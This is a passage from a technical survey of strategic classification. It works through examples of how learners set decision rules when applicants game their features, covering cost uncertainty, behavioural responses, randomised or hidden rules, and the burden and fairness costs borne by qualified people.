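$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\; 1 - y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b + k)\}$$

For a fixed rule, this is convex in $k$, so the worst cost in the set gives either the smallest or the largest $k$. The penalty described earlier makes the loss convex in the rule for each cost. The worst-case loss is then convex too, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. A learner can therefore find which extreme is worse for its current rule, adjust the rule to reduce the loss under that cost, and repeat.

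Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give one algorithm that uses all the data at each step and another that uses random samples. They prove that both approach the best worst-case value of the penalised loss. The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. They also bound the difference between the risk and the training loss for every cost in the set at once.

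These guarantees are useful only if the set contains the true cost and is not too wide. A college that allowed for moves of anywhere between 0 and 4 points could not guarantee an error rate below 20 per cent.

The rule can also change the costs. If a test becomes the main route into a college, firms may start selling cheap coaching for it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* studies this case with a two-stage robust model. Suppose applicants can always move at least 2 points, but a higher threshold attracts more coaching firms. They might then be able to move as far as 2 points plus half the amount by which the threshold exceeds 5.

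At a threshold of 7, the possible range is 2 to 3 points. A college that treated this range as fixed would choose 7.5 and expect at most 5 per cent errors. But the higher threshold would extend the range to 3.25 points, so the error rate could reach 7.5 per cent. A college that accounted for this effect would choose about 7.67, with a worst-case error rate of 6.7 per cent.

### Agents who make mistakes

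A learner that knows the cost exactly can still go wrong if it expects everyone to respond perfectly. This assumption predicts breaks in the distribution of scores that real data often lack. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that it also makes rules too strict. They prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, it leads the learner to the rule that imposes the highest costs on qualified people. A perfect responder will move whenever acceptance is worth more than the cost, so a learner that expects such responses sets a high bar to keep unqualified people out.

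One proposed alternative is a noisy response, in which each agent responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. In the admissions example, suppose each applicant misjudges the threshold by up to 1 point in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Some applicants underestimate the threshold, pay for coaching and still fail. Others overestimate it and decide that it isn't worth trying.

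If the college publishes 7, it now wrongly rejects 12.5 per cent of applicants. Any threshold from 5 to 6 has an error rate of 7.5 per cent. A college that ignored manipulation and published 5 would therefore do better than one that assumed perfect responses and published 7. Some of the applicants who used to present exactly 7 now stay where they started, so the group's scores range from 5 to 8 and the large spike in the distribution disappears.

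### A model based on prospect theory

People's mistakes may also follow a pattern. *Beyond Rational Illusion* builds on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, in which losses count for more than equal gains. An agent with true features $x$ has an expectation $r$ between 0 and 1, which is a rounded version of their original chance of acceptance. If they present $z$ and believe that their chance of acceptance is then $p$, their utility is

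$$U = \omega(p)\,(1-r)^{a} \;-\; \kappa\,\omega(1-p)\,r^{q} \;-\; \kappa\lambda\, c(x,z)^{q}$$

The first term is the pleasure of being accepted, which is smaller for someone who expected it. The second is the pain of being rejected, which is greater for someone who expected to get in. The third is the cost of moving, scaled by $\lambda$. The constant $\kappa$ is 2.25 by default, so losses count for more than twice as much as gains. The powers $a = 0.8$ and $q = 0.7$ make people less sensitive to each further unit. The function $\omega$ distorts probabilities, so that by default a 5 per cent chance feels like 11 per cent and an 80 per cent chance like 68 per cent.

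When $\lambda = 1$, an unbiased agent who is certain to fail if they stay and certain to pass if they move will accept a cost of up to 1 to move. With the default biases, the same agent will accept a cost of only up to 0.31 if they had no expectation of acceptance ($r = 0$), but up to 0.97 if they had high expectations ($r = 0.8$). A learner that assumes rational responses will therefore set too strict a standard, especially for people who think they have little chance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* calls this "over-defense".

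The paper also describes "under-defense", in which agents move further past the boundary than a rational agent would. Its example is a linear rule, but overshooting can't cause errors there, because an agent who goes further in the same direction stays on the accepted side. A linear rule would be too lenient only if unqualified people moved when it wasn't worth it.

Most of the tests use simulated agents. On six datasets, a logistic regression trained for rational agents classified between 65 and 78 per cent of biased agents correctly. Training with the prospect-theory model raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points on each dataset. When the agents were rational, the effect of the same training ranged from a 3-point loss to a 1-point gain. But the simulated biases were close to those the model assumed. In one run, the values of $\kappa$ were 1.8, 2 and 2.25, and the classifier assumed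 2.25 for everyone. These tests therefore show how much a learner gains from the model if people behave as it assumes.

Evidence from people comes from two user studies by Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025), one about hiring and one about medical treatment. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion*, participants often reacted too much or too little compared with the rational prediction. The prospect-theory model predicted their moves more closely:

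| Study | Rational model: distance from actual moves | Prospect model: distance from actual moves | Rational model: accuracy (%) | Prospect model: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.297 | 0.148 | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Medical treatment | 0.267 | 0.181 | 71.9 | 78.3 |

The distances are better evidence than the accuracy figures, because the participants had responded to the rules in the original studies and might have moved differently if they had faced the classifiers under comparison. However, the prospect model has four behavioural parameters that can be fitted to data on people's moves, which makes a closer match easier to achieve.

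### When one agent's move affects another

In all these models, each agent decides alone. But if every family buys books to impress a school, books become more expensive. Hossain and colleagues add such effects, which economists call externalities, to the model. The inner problem then becomes a game among the agents, and the learner has to predict its Nash equilibrium.

With a yes-or-no payoff, this game can have several equilibria. Suppose two applicants can each pay 1.5 to be accepted, but the price rises to 2.5 each if both try. Acceptance is worth 2, so exactly one will pay, and it could be either. If only one applicant is qualified, the learner can't tell whether its rule will make two errors or none. Hossain and colleagues define the learner's objective by the worst equilibrium, as in the pessimistic version of a bi-level program, and look for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium.

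They assume that agents value the raw score, that costs grow with the square of the distance, that any two agents harm each other equally, and that the total harm is a smooth convex function of everyone's moves. To see how this works, suppose two agents move by $m_1$ and $m_2$, a unit of movement adds 1 to the score, and the harm to each is $\tfrac14(m_1+m_2)^2$. The first agent's payoff, apart from their original score, is

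$$m_1 - \tfrac12 m_1^2 - \tfrac14(m_1+m_2)^2$$

Without the harm, each agent would move by 1. With the harm, the first agent's best response is $m_1 = (2 - m_2)/3$ and the second's is $m_2 = (2 - m_1)/3$. The only pair of moves that satisfies both equations is $m_1 = m_2 = 0.5$. A learner that ignored the externality would therefore expect twice as much manipulation as occurs.

The same answer comes from maximising a single function, called a potential:

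$$m_1 + m_2 - \tfrac12 m_1^2 - \tfrac12 m_2^2 - \tfrac14(m_1+m_2)^2$$

If either agent changes their move, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. The potential is strictly concave, so it has one maximum, which is the only equilibrium. It includes the shared harm only once, although both agents suffer it. If they could make a binding agreement, they would each move by only a third and both be better off.

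Hossain and colleagues also cover two kinds of harm that aren't convex, as long as the harm is small enough relative to the cost of manipulation. In the first, the harm depends on how much both agents manipulate, so honest people suffer none. In the second, it depends on how similar the agents' presented features are. The second kind fits the case of immigrants who move to the same underpopulated area to improve their applications and drive up housing costs there, which also harms those who sincerely want to live there.

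The learner can still learn from a sample, even if the number of applicants varies, but the guarantee applies to a sample in which each record is a whole group of applicants. The learner must know how agents harm each other as well as what their moves cost, so its assumptions about them can be wrong in one more way.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The most extensive evidence from people comes from a field experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate credit scores from phone use, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their borrowing limits. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

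Their model assumes that people value the raw score and face quadratic costs. If a rule has weights $w$ and person $i$ has a cost matrix $C_i$, the person shifts their behaviour from $x_i$ to $x_i + C_i^{-1}w$. The learner fits its rule to the shifted behaviour:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \big[\,y_i - b - w\cdot(x_i + C_i^{-1}w)\,\big]^2$$

If everyone had the same cost matrix, adjusting the intercept $b$ could offset the shift, so manipulation reduces accuracy here only because it is easier for some people than for others.

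Differences in how much effort agents need to change their features can also help the learner. Suppose all applicants to a college have a score of 5, so their scores don't distinguish the qualified from the unqualified. Raising a score by one point takes 0.5 units of effort for qualified applicants and 1 for unqualified ones. If the college sets a threshold of 8, qualified applicants need 1.5 units to reach it and unqualified applicants need 3. If admission is worth more than 1.5 units of effort but less than 3, only the qualified get in.

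To estimate the costs, the researchers first recorded behaviour in weeks without incentives. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen people a random payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text they sent. The researchers had also discussed with participants how to change each behaviour, to imitate what people would eventually discover for themselves.

For each extra US cent per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, reports cost estimates that imply a similar response of about 29 texts. The same incentive would lead to two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call. Complex patterns, such as how much the length of someone's calls varies, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation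 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It randomly assigned them an ordinary rule or a manipulation-aware one, and either kept the rule secret or showed them the formula, with sliders to calculate what different behaviour would earn. Showing people the formula reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 23 per cent on average, compared with only about 8 per cent for manipulation-aware rules.

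This is direct evidence that estimating costs can make a published rule more accurate with real people, but the setting fitted the model well. Within the payment limits, each change in behaviour earned a proportional reward, so participants had reason to act like raw-score agents. A lender that only approves or rejects loans gives people different incentives. Some of the predictions were also weak to begin with. A rule based on three behaviours explained 62 per cent of the variation in overall phone activity, but only 1.8 per cent of the variation in income and 0.4 per cent in intelligence scores.

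Paying people to manipulate is an expensive way to learn their costs, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical incentives. The answers understated how much the costs differ between behaviours. They implied that an outgoing call was about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as a text, whereas the experiment implied a ratio of about 14. Even these rough estimates could be useful. According to the researchers' fitted model, publishing the ordinary rule for income would raise its typical error from \$3.57 to \$3.88. Once published, a rule based on the survey costs would have an error of \$3.64, and one based on the experimental costs would have an error of \$3.59.

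Estimating the costs also doesn't require observing the same person for many weeks, which matters for a lender whose customers each apply only once. When Björkegren and colleagues kept one randomly chosen week of incentives per person and averaged the results over many draws, the costs had a correlation of 0.9987 with the full estimates. A single draw is noisier, so such a lender would need many more than 1,557 applicants to estimate the costs as precisely.

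## Does the learner gain by randomising or hiding its rule?

So far the learner has published one fixed rule. It could instead publish a lottery over rules, reveal only part of its rule, or keep the rule secret. Each option changes what agents expect to gain by moving.

A leader can gain from randomising because a risk is sometimes enough to deter a follower. Suppose a bus company charges a fare of 3 and fines fare dodgers 100. If it announces that it will check a random 5 per cent of passengers, dodging has an expected cost of 5, so everyone buys a ticket. The company has to carry out the checks, even though they catch nobody once everyone has a ticket and it would save money by cancelling them.

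### A lottery on a test with a maximum score

A randomised classifier gives each set of features $z$ a probability of acceptance, $p(z)$. The expected outcome is $2p(z) - 1$, so an agent maximises

$$2p(z) - 1 - c(x,z)$$

If each extra point of score costs 1, nobody gains by moving as long as $p$ rises by at most 0.5 per point.

In the original admissions example a lottery can't help, because a threshold of 7 already makes no errors. But it does help in the version where the test stops at 10 and only people who start at 9 or above are qualified. No threshold in that version has an error rate below 10 per cent. If the probability of acceptance instead rises steadily from 0 at a score of 8 to 1 at a score of 10, nobody moves. On average, the college then wrongly accepts a quarter of the people between 8 and 9 and wrongly rejects a quarter of those between 9 and 10, so its error rate is 5 per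 cent.

The learner can do better by giving only the qualified people a reason to move. The probability rises to 0.5 at a score of 9 as before, stays there until just below 10, and jumps to 1 at 10. Someone at 9.5 now gives up 0.5 by moving to 10 and gains 1, so they move. Someone at 8.5 already has a 25 per cent chance and would only break even by giving up 1.5 for a certain place, so they stay. The error rate falls to 2.5 per cent, the lowest any lottery can achieve.

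| Rule | Who moves | Error rate (%) | Expected payoff at 8.5 | Expected payoff at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10 | Everyone between 8 and 10 | 10 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady rise | Nobody | 5 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise, then a jump at 10 | Everyone between 9 and 10 | 2.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 |

The agents' expected payoffs are the same under all three rules. The person at 8.5 has the same expected payoff whether they give up 1.5 to get in or face a 75 per cent risk of rejection, but only the rejections make the college more accurate.

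### When a lottery beats every fixed rule

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules on a single feature. A lottery helps when the threshold the learner needs doesn't exist, because scores have a maximum or because costs jump. In the paper's simplest example, half the population is unqualified with a score of 1, and half is qualified with the top score of 2. Acceptance is worth 2, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 1. Every fixed rule classifies only half of the people correctly. Accepting a score of 2 for certain and a score of 1 with probability 0.5 stops anyone from moving and is right 75 per cent of the time.

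They also claim that a lottery can separate two groups whose members can switch places for free. The example assumes that agents pick the worthwhile move with the highest acceptance probability, not the one with the best payoff. Ordinary best responders in the two groups would face identical options, so a lottery could separate them only through how they break ties.

Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the manipulation costs of qualified people, with acceptance worth 1. They prove that there is always a most efficient rule under which nobody moves, if moving to a less qualified position is free and a detour never costs less than a direct move. In the table, both lotteries have an efficiency of 95 per cent, because the jump's extra accuracy equals the cost to qualified people of reaching 10. The threshold has an efficiency of 87.5 per cent.

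Like the bus company, the college has to keep to the rule it announced. Nobody moves under the steady rise, so the college could then make no errors by accepting exactly the people at 9 or above. Braverman and Garg prove that a learner always has a reason to abandon a lottery that is more accurate than every fixed rule. If it had no such reason, half the people at each score where it randomises would have to be qualified, since otherwise it would do better to accept or reject everyone at that score. But then randomising at those scores would gain nothing, and some fixed rule would be at least as accurate.

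Noise in the features can deter gaming without the learner having to promise to keep to its rule. In the example with two scores, suppose the test is unreliable, so that unqualified people score 2 half of the time, while qualified people always do. The college accepts everyone who scores 2. An unqualified person could pay 1 to be sure of scoring 2, but the benefit would also be only 1, so they don't. Accuracy is again 75 per cent. Two thirds of the people who score 2 are qualified, so the college has no reason to change its rule. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to restrict what a college can see than to make it stick to a lottery.

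Noise also destroys information, so the net benefit can be small. In another of their examples, a single rule applies to two equally large groups, one of which has ten times the manipulation cost of the other. If nobody manipulated, the learner would be more accurate than if it rejected everyone. Their formulas imply that a learner with noisy features keeps 91 per cent of that gain, compared with 88 per cent for the best threshold without noise.

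### Mixing two rules

Geary and Gouk allow any number of features and any class of rules. The best lottery over rules is never worse than the best fixed rule, because the learner can put all the probability on one rule. It can't be better if some fixed rule makes no errors.

Suppose a school can examine each applicant in only one of two subjects. Qualified applicants know both. Unqualified applicants can cram for either with 1.2 units of effort, and admission is worth 2 units to them. If the school announces the subject, they cram for it and pass. If it draws the subject at random after they have prepared, cramming for one subject gives them an even chance of admission, which is worth only 1 unit, and cramming for both guarantees admission but takes 2.4 units. Nobody crams, and the school makes no errors. Randomising helps only if cramming for a subject takes between 1 and 2 units. If it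 takes less, unqualified applicants cram for both, and if it takes more, they wouldn't cram even for an announced subject.

The same lottery would do harm if the people who needed to cram were qualified. Geary and Gouk give an exact condition for a mixture that uses each of two rules half of the time. It depends on three kinds of people:

- Some would move to satisfy one or both rules if the learner published them separately, but stay put under the mixture.
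- Some would move for either rule, but under the mixture they satisfy only one.
- Some already satisfy one rule and would move for the other, but under the mixture they settle for what they have.

All of these people are less likely to be accepted under the mixture. The mixture therefore has a lower error rate than the average of the two rules if more of them are unqualified than qualified, counting twice those who would have moved for either rule and now stay put. If the two rules also tie as the best fixed rules, the mixture has a lower error rate than every fixed rule.

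An earlier version of the paper gave simpler conditions: the best fixed rule makes some errors, and two equally good rules have no best response in common. These aren't sufficient. The proof assumes that agents' best responses maximise the learner's error, which is true of adversaries but not of qualified applicants.

Geary and Gouk report that mixing decision trees raised balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, by 0.08 to 0.15 in experiments on three datasets. These are favourable cases, because they picked a manipulation cost for each dataset and chose pools of trees that people would have to game in different ways.

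The earlier version also argues that learning a lottery takes no more data than learning a fixed rule, but its proof is flawed. If agents' responses are held fixed, a lottery's loss is an average of its rules' losses, so the lottery can't fit random labels better than the best of those rules. The excess risk then shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ records. But responses aren't fixed, and the proof wrongly assumes that the same response is the worst case for every sample. The same argument would give a similar bound for fixed rules, which is contradicted by Filmus and colleagues' construction, where the VC dimension goes from 1 to infinity once agents respond.

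### Equal applicants, unequal decisions

Under a lottery, two applicants with the same score can get opposite decisions, and the college can't give the rejected one any reason except bad luck. A lottery may also be illegal. Braverman and Garg note that some jurisdictions require college admissions to be deterministic.

The college can give everyone with the same score in the same year the same decision by drawing a single threshold for all applicants after they have taken the test, with every value between 8 and 10 equally likely. Each score has the same chance of passing as under the steady rise, so nobody has a reason to move. However, error rates and standards vary more from year to year. A noisy test also gives equal scores equal decisions, although luck then affects the scores.

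Another reply is that fixed rules can be unequal too. Geary and Gouk point out that a fixed rule can disadvantage people who can't or won't game it, and that a lottery may remove the need for gaming.

Neither reply deals with applicants who can enter several lotteries. An applicant at 8.5 has a 25 per cent chance at one college under the steady rise, but a 58 per cent chance of getting into at least one of three colleges that draw independently. The colleges would have to coordinate their probabilities, and each would be tempted to drop its lottery while the others kept theirs.

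### Revealing part of a fixed rule

The learner can also create uncertainty by using a fixed rule and withholding some of its details. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, agents share a prior probability for each rule the learner might be using. The learner announces a set of rules that must include the true one. Agents discard the rules outside this set, rescale the remaining probabilities and maximise their expected payoff.

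Suppose the college uses a threshold of 10 on the test whose scores stop at 10, but applicants think that thresholds of 6, 8.5 and 10 are equally likely.

| What the college reveals | Who presents a score of 10 | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone above 9.33 | 3.3 |
| The threshold is not 6 | Everyone above 9 | 0 |
| The threshold is 10 | Everyone above 8 | 10 |

Ruling out 6 makes applicants think it more likely that they need a 10. For someone who already has 8.5, reaching 10 is now worth 1 instead of 0.67, which is enough to get the qualified people between 9 and 9.33 to do it. Full disclosure makes reaching 10 worth 2, so the unqualified people between 8 and 9 do it too.

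An example in the paper works in a similar way and raises accuracy from 55 to 100 per cent. The 55 per cent baseline is weak, because rejecting everyone would be right 95 per cent of the time, but the paper's set of thresholds excludes that option. The gain also depends on applicants' mistaken beliefs. The college never uses 8.5, and applicants who compare results over a few years will work that out. A school that secretly examined everyone in the same subject every year would lose its advantage in the same way, but it would keep the advantage if it really drew the subject at random.

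Uncertainty can also make the agent's problem intractable. With $n$ possible rules, an agent has to decide which of the $2^n$ combinations to satisfy. The paper's hardness proof constructs a case in which one combination of $n/2$ rules gives the agent a slight net gain and no other combination gives any. Finding that combination takes on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ searches for the lowest-cost point that satisfies a given combination, even with two features and ordinary distance, because there are so many combinations of that size (184,756 when $n = 20$).

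The agent's problem is easier if the rules are linear and there are few features. With two features, twenty rules divide the plane into at most 211 regions, and the agent can check the point in each that takes the least effort to reach. The agent can also find a good approximation quickly if preparing for each test makes the next one easier to pass. Choosing what to reveal is NP-hard for the learner under arbitrary priors, even with a single score, but the learner can do it efficiently if the prior is uniform.

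Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that agents have no prior over the rules and move only if every rule in the announced set would then accept them. The learner chooses the set and the true rule together. With linear rules, the region that all the rules accept can have corners, so the learner can separate groups that no single line could. On synthetic data built to show this, accuracy was 88.4 per cent with one announced rule, 94.5 with two and 99.2 with three.

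This kind of learner could suppress manipulation altogether by including a rule that nobody can satisfy, so Hikri and Rosenfeld include a regulator that limits how vague the learner can be. For example, on the test that stops at 10, the college could say that the threshold is either 9 or 11 and then use 9. Cautious applicants would all stay put, and the college would make no errors. If applicants instead thought the two thresholds equally likely, those between 8 and 9 would move to 9 and get in. Vagueness also has to be included in training. On employment data, adding it afterwards to a rule trained for full disclosure soon reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent.

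### Keeping the rule secret

If the learner reveals nothing, agents may try to infer the rule from other people's results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that keeps its rule secret but chooses it as if agents knew it. Suppose that in the original admissions example the college uses a threshold of 7 and applicants infer that it is 6.9. Applicants who raise their scores stop at 6.9 and fail, and those who start between 6.9 and 7 stay where they are because they think they already pass. The college therefore rejects everyone who started between 5 and 7, all of whom are qualified. Its error rate is 20 per cent, although only 1 per cent of original scores lie between the two thresholds. If applicants had inferred 7.1 instead, only those between 5 and 5.1 would have given up, and the error rate would have been 1 per cent.

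Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the error rate the price of opacity. Let $f$ be the true rule, $\hat f$ the rule that agents infer, and $E$ the set of people whose decision depends on which of the two they respond to. Everyone in $E$ would get in under a public rule and fails under a secret one. Secrecy therefore corrects the decisions about unqualified people in $E$ and spoils those about qualified ones. The unqualified ones can't outnumber the public rule's errors, so the price is positive whenever

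$$\Pr[x \in E] > 2R(f)$$

In the example, $E$ contains 20 per cent of applicants and $R(f)$ is zero.

In a test on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, simulated applicants each had to infer the learner's rule from a sample of its decisions on other people's requests. Hiding the rule raised the learner's error by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 when each applicant saw 4,096 decisions.

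The result depends on the learner not anticipating the agents' mistakes. If the college knew that applicants always guess 0.1 too low, it could use a threshold of 5. Everyone who moved would stop at 4.9 and fail, and the college would make no errors. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, the learner has this kind of knowledge because it knows the agents' prior, which is why withholding information can help there. Even without such knowledge, the price of opacity can be negative, as Ghalme and colleagues found in one simulation, because misinformed agents who should fail sometimes do.

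Secrecy can also slow a learner that updates its rule. Shao and colleagues study agents who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each earlier rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. A new rule takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds to dominate this average, so agents keep responding to rules the learner has already abandoned. In the worst case, a deterministic learner can make about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as it would with public rules, or ten times as many if $\gamma = 0.9$. This comparison assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. A learner that already knew this rule could use it in every round, and hiding it would make no difference once the agents' average contained nothing else.

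## What does maximising accuracy leave out?

At a threshold of 7, the college in the admissions example makes no errors, but qualified people who start between 5 and 7 must pay for coaching. They pay 1 on average, which is 0.4 when averaged over all qualified people. Strategic risk counts only wrong decisions, so minimising it ignores these costs.

### The burden on qualified people

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* calls this average cost the social burden of a rule:

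$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z:\, f(z)=1} c(x,z) \;\Big|\; y = +1\Big]$$

The burden includes the full cost of getting accepted even for people who would give up, so it doesn't depend on how people actually respond. In the example, a threshold $t$ between 5 and 10 has a burden of $(t-5)^2/10$. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes as many errors as raising it from 6 to 7, but adds a third as much to the burden.

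The paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable if the cost of a move depends only on how likely people with the old and new features are to be qualified, and if moving to a less promising position is free. Every rule then has the same effect as a threshold on that likelihood. The learner can do better than the rule it would use without manipulation only by raising the threshold, and this increases the burden. (The paper uses labels 0 and 1, so acceptance is worth 1 instead of 2, but the argument works for any value.)

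Every threshold from 5 to 7 is therefore defensible, depending on how much the burden matters. One of the paper's examples is an organisation that gives out aid after a disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their features, but false claims use up scarce supplies, so the paper recommends a threshold in the middle.

### Who pays

The burden can also fall unevenly. If two groups have the same features but every move has $\kappa$ times the cost for one of them, the gap between their burdens is $\kappa - 1$ times the burden on the lower-cost group. A stricter rule therefore widens the gap. The paper proves a similar result for groups with equal costs, if the qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified than those of the other.

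Credit scores show this second pattern. In a sample of 301,536 US scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Let $F_b(s)$ and $F_w(s)$ be the shares of each group's repaying borrowers who score below $s$. If raising a score by one point costs $\alpha$, the gap in burden at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\alpha \int_0^\tau \big(F_b(s) - F_w(s)\big)\, ds$$

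In the data, $F_b$ is at least as large as $F_w$ at every score, so the gap never shrinks as the threshold rises. Nobody measured what it costs borrowers to raise their scores, so $\alpha$ is an assumption, but under this linear model it affects only the size of the gap.

Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, look at errors instead of costs. Each group has its own cost function, and the learner minimises the error rate of whichever group has the highest:

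$$\min_f\; \max_g\; \Pr\left[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq y \;\middle|\; \text{group } g \,\right]$$

In the earlier example with unequal costs, half the applicants paid 1 per point and the other half paid 0.5. Every threshold from 7 to 9 had an overall error rate of 10 per cent, but the groups fare very differently:

| Threshold | Errors, low-cost group (%) | Errors, high-cost group (%) | Burden, low-cost group | Burden, high-cost group |
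|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The minimax rule is a threshold of 8. This is an odd kind of fairness, because all the errors at a threshold of 7 are admissions of unqualified people from the low-cost group. To reduce them, the college rejects a fifth of the qualified people in the high-cost group and more than doubles the burden on both groups. Diana and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier work defines fairness by costs, and they cite Keswani and Celis (2023), who maximise accuracy subject to a limit on the gap in burden.

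For separable costs that meet some further conditions, their learner sets one threshold for each group's cost function and tries every combination, which is practical only when there are few groups. For other costs, it trains a rule, gives more weight to the groups with the most errors, and repeats. It then draws one of these rules at random and, unlike in the last section's lotteries, publishes it before anyone responds, so each group's expected error rate is a simple average over the rules. For example, drawing a threshold of 7 or 9 with equal probability gives both groups an expected error rate of 10 per cent.

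With four groups, getting within 5 percentage points of the minimax value takes about 4,400 rounds of training. Each round requires finding the best rule for the weighted data, which can be NP-hard, so the experiments used a shifted linear rule instead. When all groups could move equally far, training with the shifted rule did about as well as training without manipulation and then shifting the result by the average distance people could move. Its advantage grew as the groups' abilities to manipulate diverged.

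### Putting costs into the outer problem

A learner that cares about the burden can add it to its objective:

$$\min_f\; \Pr\left[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq y \,\right] + \lambda\, B(f)$$

In the original admissions example, the best threshold stays at 7 for $\lambda$ up to 0.25. For larger $\lambda$, it is $5 + 1/(2\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a threshold of 6.

Levanon and Rosenfeld add penalties like this to the surrogate loss and train with the gradient method described earlier. Their burden penalty adds up the lowest cost of acceptance for each qualified person in the sample. A second penalty rewards a high average payoff for everyone, counting both outcomes and costs. The third promotes recourse, which is a rejected person's ability to earn acceptance at a reasonable cost:

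$$\sum_i s\big(-h(x_i)\big)\; s\big(-h(\Delta_f(x_i))\big), \qquad s(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

A term is large only if the rule rejects the person both before and after they respond. Someone with a score of -3 who does not move adds 0.91, while someone who moves from -1 to the boundary adds 0.37.

They tested all three on a balanced sample of 3,000 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. Mild penalties greatly improved each measure "at little or no cost to accuracy". They show the trade-off only as curves, without an exact figure for the accuracy lost.

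The result is plausible. If the error rate varies smoothly with the rule, it is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small step away from the most accurate rule barely increases the error, while the burden starts to fall immediately. The admissions example differs because its error rate has a sharp corner at 7, and lowering the threshold by 0.1 reduces accuracy by one percentage point.

The recourse penalty also doesn't depend on whether people are qualified. The rejected people who can earn acceptance are those between 5 and 7 when the threshold is 7, and those between 3 and 5 when it is 5. The college doesn't want anyone in the second group. Recourse is easier to defend if the effort of earning acceptance makes people better qualified.

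### When effort changes the outcome

Suppose the coaching teaches the subject itself, so that someone who raises their score from 4 to 5 becomes qualified. Any threshold from 5 to 7 then gives no errors, so maximising accuracy doesn't favour one over another. With a threshold of 7, no unqualified person studies, and people between 5 and 7 pay for coaching although they are already qualified. With a threshold of 5, everyone between 3 and 5, a fifth of the population, studies and becomes qualified, and nobody who was already qualified pays anything.

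Coaching may also produce some real learning. If half of each extra point is real, a person who starts at $x$ and presents $t$ ends up with a true score of $(x+t)/2$. A threshold of 5 lets in people whose true scores end up between 4 and 5, so the error rate is 20 per cent. With a threshold of 6, everyone who moves starts at 4 or above and ends at 5 or above, so there are no errors, and a tenth of the population becomes qualified.

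With several features, the learner can also influence which ones people change. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, sort features into improvable ones such as education, manipulable ones such as social media presence, and immutable ones such as age. Let $x^{I}$ be what a person would present if they could change only improvable features, and $x^{M}$ what they would present if they could change only manipulable ones. The learner solves

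$$\min_f\; \Pr\left[f(x^{M}) \neq y\right] + \lambda\, \Pr\left[f(x^{I}) \neq +1\right]$$

The first term penalises errors caused by gaming, and the second rewards the learner when people can be accepted through improvement alone. If $\lambda$ is very large, the learner accepts everybody.

The weights of a linear rule determine how people change their features. In the paper's experiments, changing one improvable feature by $a$ and one manipulable feature by $b$ costs $\sqrt{a^2 + 0.2\,b^2}$. If the rule gives both features a weight of 1, people change the manipulable feature five times as much as the improvable one. Cutting the manipulable feature's weight to 0.2 makes them change both equally. Only a weight of zero stops the gaming, but then the learner can no longer use the information in that feature.

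The table compares this method with two simpler ones. The first percentage in each cell is the error rate if people change only manipulable features. The second is the share of unqualified people who could get in by changing only improvable features.

| Dataset | Drop manipulable features | Anticipate all changes, labels fixed | Constructive adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 29.7 / 40.8 | 36.9 / 34.6 | 29.4 / 55.5 |
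| Adult income | 33.6 / 61.7 | 28.6 / 31.9 | 29.0 / 52.1 |
| German credit | 36.1 / 34.0 | 37.1 / 29.1 | 34.2 / 53.0 |
| Spam | 10.2 / 16.9 | 16.1 / 18.2 | 14.7 / 39.8 |

Constructive adaptation gave far more people a way to be accepted by improving than anticipating all changes did, with similar or lower error rates. But real people would change both improvable and manipulable features, mostly the manipulable ones because they are easier to change. The improvement figure also counts people who would be accepted, whether or not their true outcomes improved.

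### Predicting labels that move

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, keep accuracy as the only goal but judge each decision against the label a person has after responding. Some features are causal, as savings are for repaying a loan. Others are only correlated with an unobserved cause $u$, as the number of credit cards might be with financial discipline. If $x_c'$ is the causal part of what a person presents and $Y$ is the function that determines outcomes, the learner's problem is

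$$\min_f\; \Pr\left[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq Y(x_c',\, u) \,\right]$$

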